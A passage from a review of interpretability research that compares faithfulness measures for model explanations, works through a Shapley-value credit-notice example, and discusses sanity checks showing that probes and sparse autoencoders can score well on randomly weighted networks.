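| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |

Each measure failed to do significantly better than guessing, which would score 0.50, on at least one combination of task and model. Paraphrasing was the most dependable measure, scoring above 0.50 in all eight cases, but the difference was significant in only five. On the fact-checking task, the filler-token test did very well with Qwen but worse than guessing with Gemma. No measure was significantly better than guessing on the multi-step questions, but there were only 200 of them, so a score had to reach about 0.57 to be significant.

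Simulatability and the inserted-word test score near zero because their coarse verdicts are usually the same for both explanations, and ties again count as failures. The low scores therefore mean that these tests usually cannot tell the two explanations apart, not that they rate the unfaithful one higher. When Zaman and Srivastava reduced the filler-token test to a yes-or-no verdict, its score for Qwen on fact checking fell from 0.82 to 0.01, which supports Siegel and colleagues' case for measuring the size of an effect.

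Editing avoids assuming that established methods are faithful, but it depends on the edits working. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by testing whether the faithful explanation was less surprising to the edited model than the unfaithful one. For fact checking it nearly always was, but for analogies it was less than half the time. Gemma's 0.94 for analogies is therefore weak evidence for CC-SHAP, since the explanations treated as faithful may not have been. Even when an edit works, the model may not have used the edited fact to reach its answer.

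When researchers don't know which explanations are faithful, they can still compare measures with each other. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two measures gave opposite verdicts on an average of 48 percent of written explanations for common-sense questions, close to the 50 percent expected from two coin tosses. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) examines how far measures agree when researchers optimise a model, but explicitly does not claim to verify that the measures are valid. Agreement would not prove validity, because two measures can share a bias. Human judgements cannot establish which explanations are faithful either, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, and *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) raises the same doubt about human judgements of chains of thought.

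### Different measures, different claims

These studies mostly treat disagreement as a sign that some measures are bad. In 2026, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega argued in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that measures also disagree because they test different claims. They write each measure in the form

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega; s)\bigr],$$

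where $e$ is the explanation, $x$ is the input and $s$ is the model's score for its original output. The formula has three parts:

- The *comparisons* $\nu$ are the altered inputs to compare with the original.
- The *assessment* $\ell$ states what counts in the explanation's favour in each comparison.
- The *aggregation* $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments, usually by averaging them.

For comprehensiveness, the comparison is the text without the rationale, and a large fall in the score counts in the explanation's favour. For sufficiency, the comparison is the rationale alone, and a score that stays high counts in its favour. AOPC assesses each comparison as comprehensiveness does, but makes more of them. A fourth measure, infidelity, tests whether importance scores predict the size of changes in the output:

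$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi \cdot I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $\phi$ is the list of importance scores and $I$ is a random change to the input. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures in this form.

The proof that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can contradict each other uses a small model with four features. The model's score is 20 when all four are present. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, feature 2 alone by 3, feature 3 alone by 2, and feature 4 alone by 1. With only two features present, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. The table compares three explanations, using only each explanation's top two features for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

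| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure gives the best score to a different explanation. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but keeping only its top two features preserves just 1 of the 20 points. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't especially strange.

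All three measures are correct about the claims they test. A highlighted word can mean that the prediction depends on the word, or that the word is enough to produce it. Only the second claim was true of "bad" in the earlier review that also contained "mediocre". Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring explanations to be faithful doesn't settle which claim to test. They want researchers to justify that choice by how people will use the explanation, instead of looking for a single correct measure.

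Their framework covers only feature attributions and selected rationales, and only those tests that run a fixed model on altered inputs. It excludes circuits, explanations that models write, and ROAR, which retrains the model. It also includes only measures that judge an explanation by the model's scores, so the finding that all eight measures share one standard of accuracy follows partly from this restriction. Some researchers, including Jacovi and Goldberg, define faithfulness differently, requiring an explanation to match the model's internal process, and the framework can't settle which definition is right.

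### A credit notice

Shanklin and colleagues apply their argument to a law that requires US lenders to state the "principal reasons" when they refuse credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference applicant among the model's inputs.

Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The two interacting factors share the 4 points equally, so each has a Shapley value of 2. A notice with room for two reasons therefore lists late payments and inquiries.

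Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's use of credit, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. This is a serious drawback because one purpose of the notices is to help people correct errors and improve their applications.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a replacement rule. They do think the purpose of the notice favours using someone who only just qualified as the reference applicant, since the notice should explain how the applicant fell short of approval. The Wells Fargo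 researchers allow this choice, but their illustration uses a much stronger applicant.

### Explanations of random networks

A measure can also give a good score to an explanation of a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects examples from nearly every kind of method, including probes, sparse autoencoders, circuits, causal abstraction, and the heatmaps that stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights.

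Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of many sizes and on versions of those models with random weights. In many settings, the autoencoders for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained models, both on the interpretability of their features and on reconstructing the activations.

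Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised and then fixed either the directions of an autoencoder's features or the pattern of when they were active. These autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, although they accounted for about 71 percent of the variance. Reconstructing the data well is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

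An explanation of a random network can be true. Such a network still computes an output from its input, and LIME could correctly identify which words affect that output. The mistake is to present the result as evidence of something the network has learned. A random network also gives each word a consistent vector, so a probe can learn to recognise the vector for "great".

*Dead Salmons* compares probes on a trained BERT model with probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. In a test using the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in the random networks, although the later layers showed an upward trend. In a similar test for parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

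### Treating explanations as estimates

*Dead Salmons* proposes to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, which could have come out differently with other data or settings. The first safeguard is to repeat the whole analysis on $B$ random networks and calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random networks that score at least as well}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If the trained network beats all 20 random networks, $\hat{p}$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper calls this a low bar. To find out where the information comes from, researchers can also randomise only some layers, or compare the network with an earlier stage of its own training.

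The other recommendations are about reporting. Researchers should state which questions the explanation is meant to answer, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured errors. They should also report how much error remains and how much the explanation varies with the data and random seed. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them instead of picking one.

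The paper considers this last problem the most fundamental. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with only B. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because the two are the same size. But if a researcher sets B to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1 and the circuit with only A outputs 0. Setting A to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only B, which leaves only the circuit with both parts. If some explanation matches the network exactly on every test, adding tests can only reduce the number of explanations that fit. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

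### Where the two diagnoses agree and conflict

Both papers hold that no explanation is best for every purpose. Researchers have to decide what question an explanation should answer before evidence can show whether it is right. Both papers also recommend that researchers publish the choices they usually leave implicit in their methods.

Shanklin and colleagues disagree with *Dead Salmons* about the main problem. They start from one explanation that different measures judge differently, and consider much of this disagreement legitimate. *Dead Salmons* starts from incompatible explanations that all score well on the same measure, which it treats as a failure of the evidence. Its main remedy for redundant mechanisms is to test more interventions. Shanklin and colleagues consider an extra comparison useful only if the explanation makes a claim about it. For example, a credit notice need not predict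 how the model treats applicants with excellent records, so a wrong prediction about them would not make the notice unfaithful.

Neither remedy can replace the other. In the credit example, the formula gives one exact set of Shapley values, but people can still dispute which two reasons the applicant should receive. With sparse autoencoders, even if researchers agreed completely on the claim that the network computes with certain features, the usual scores would still be too weak to support it.
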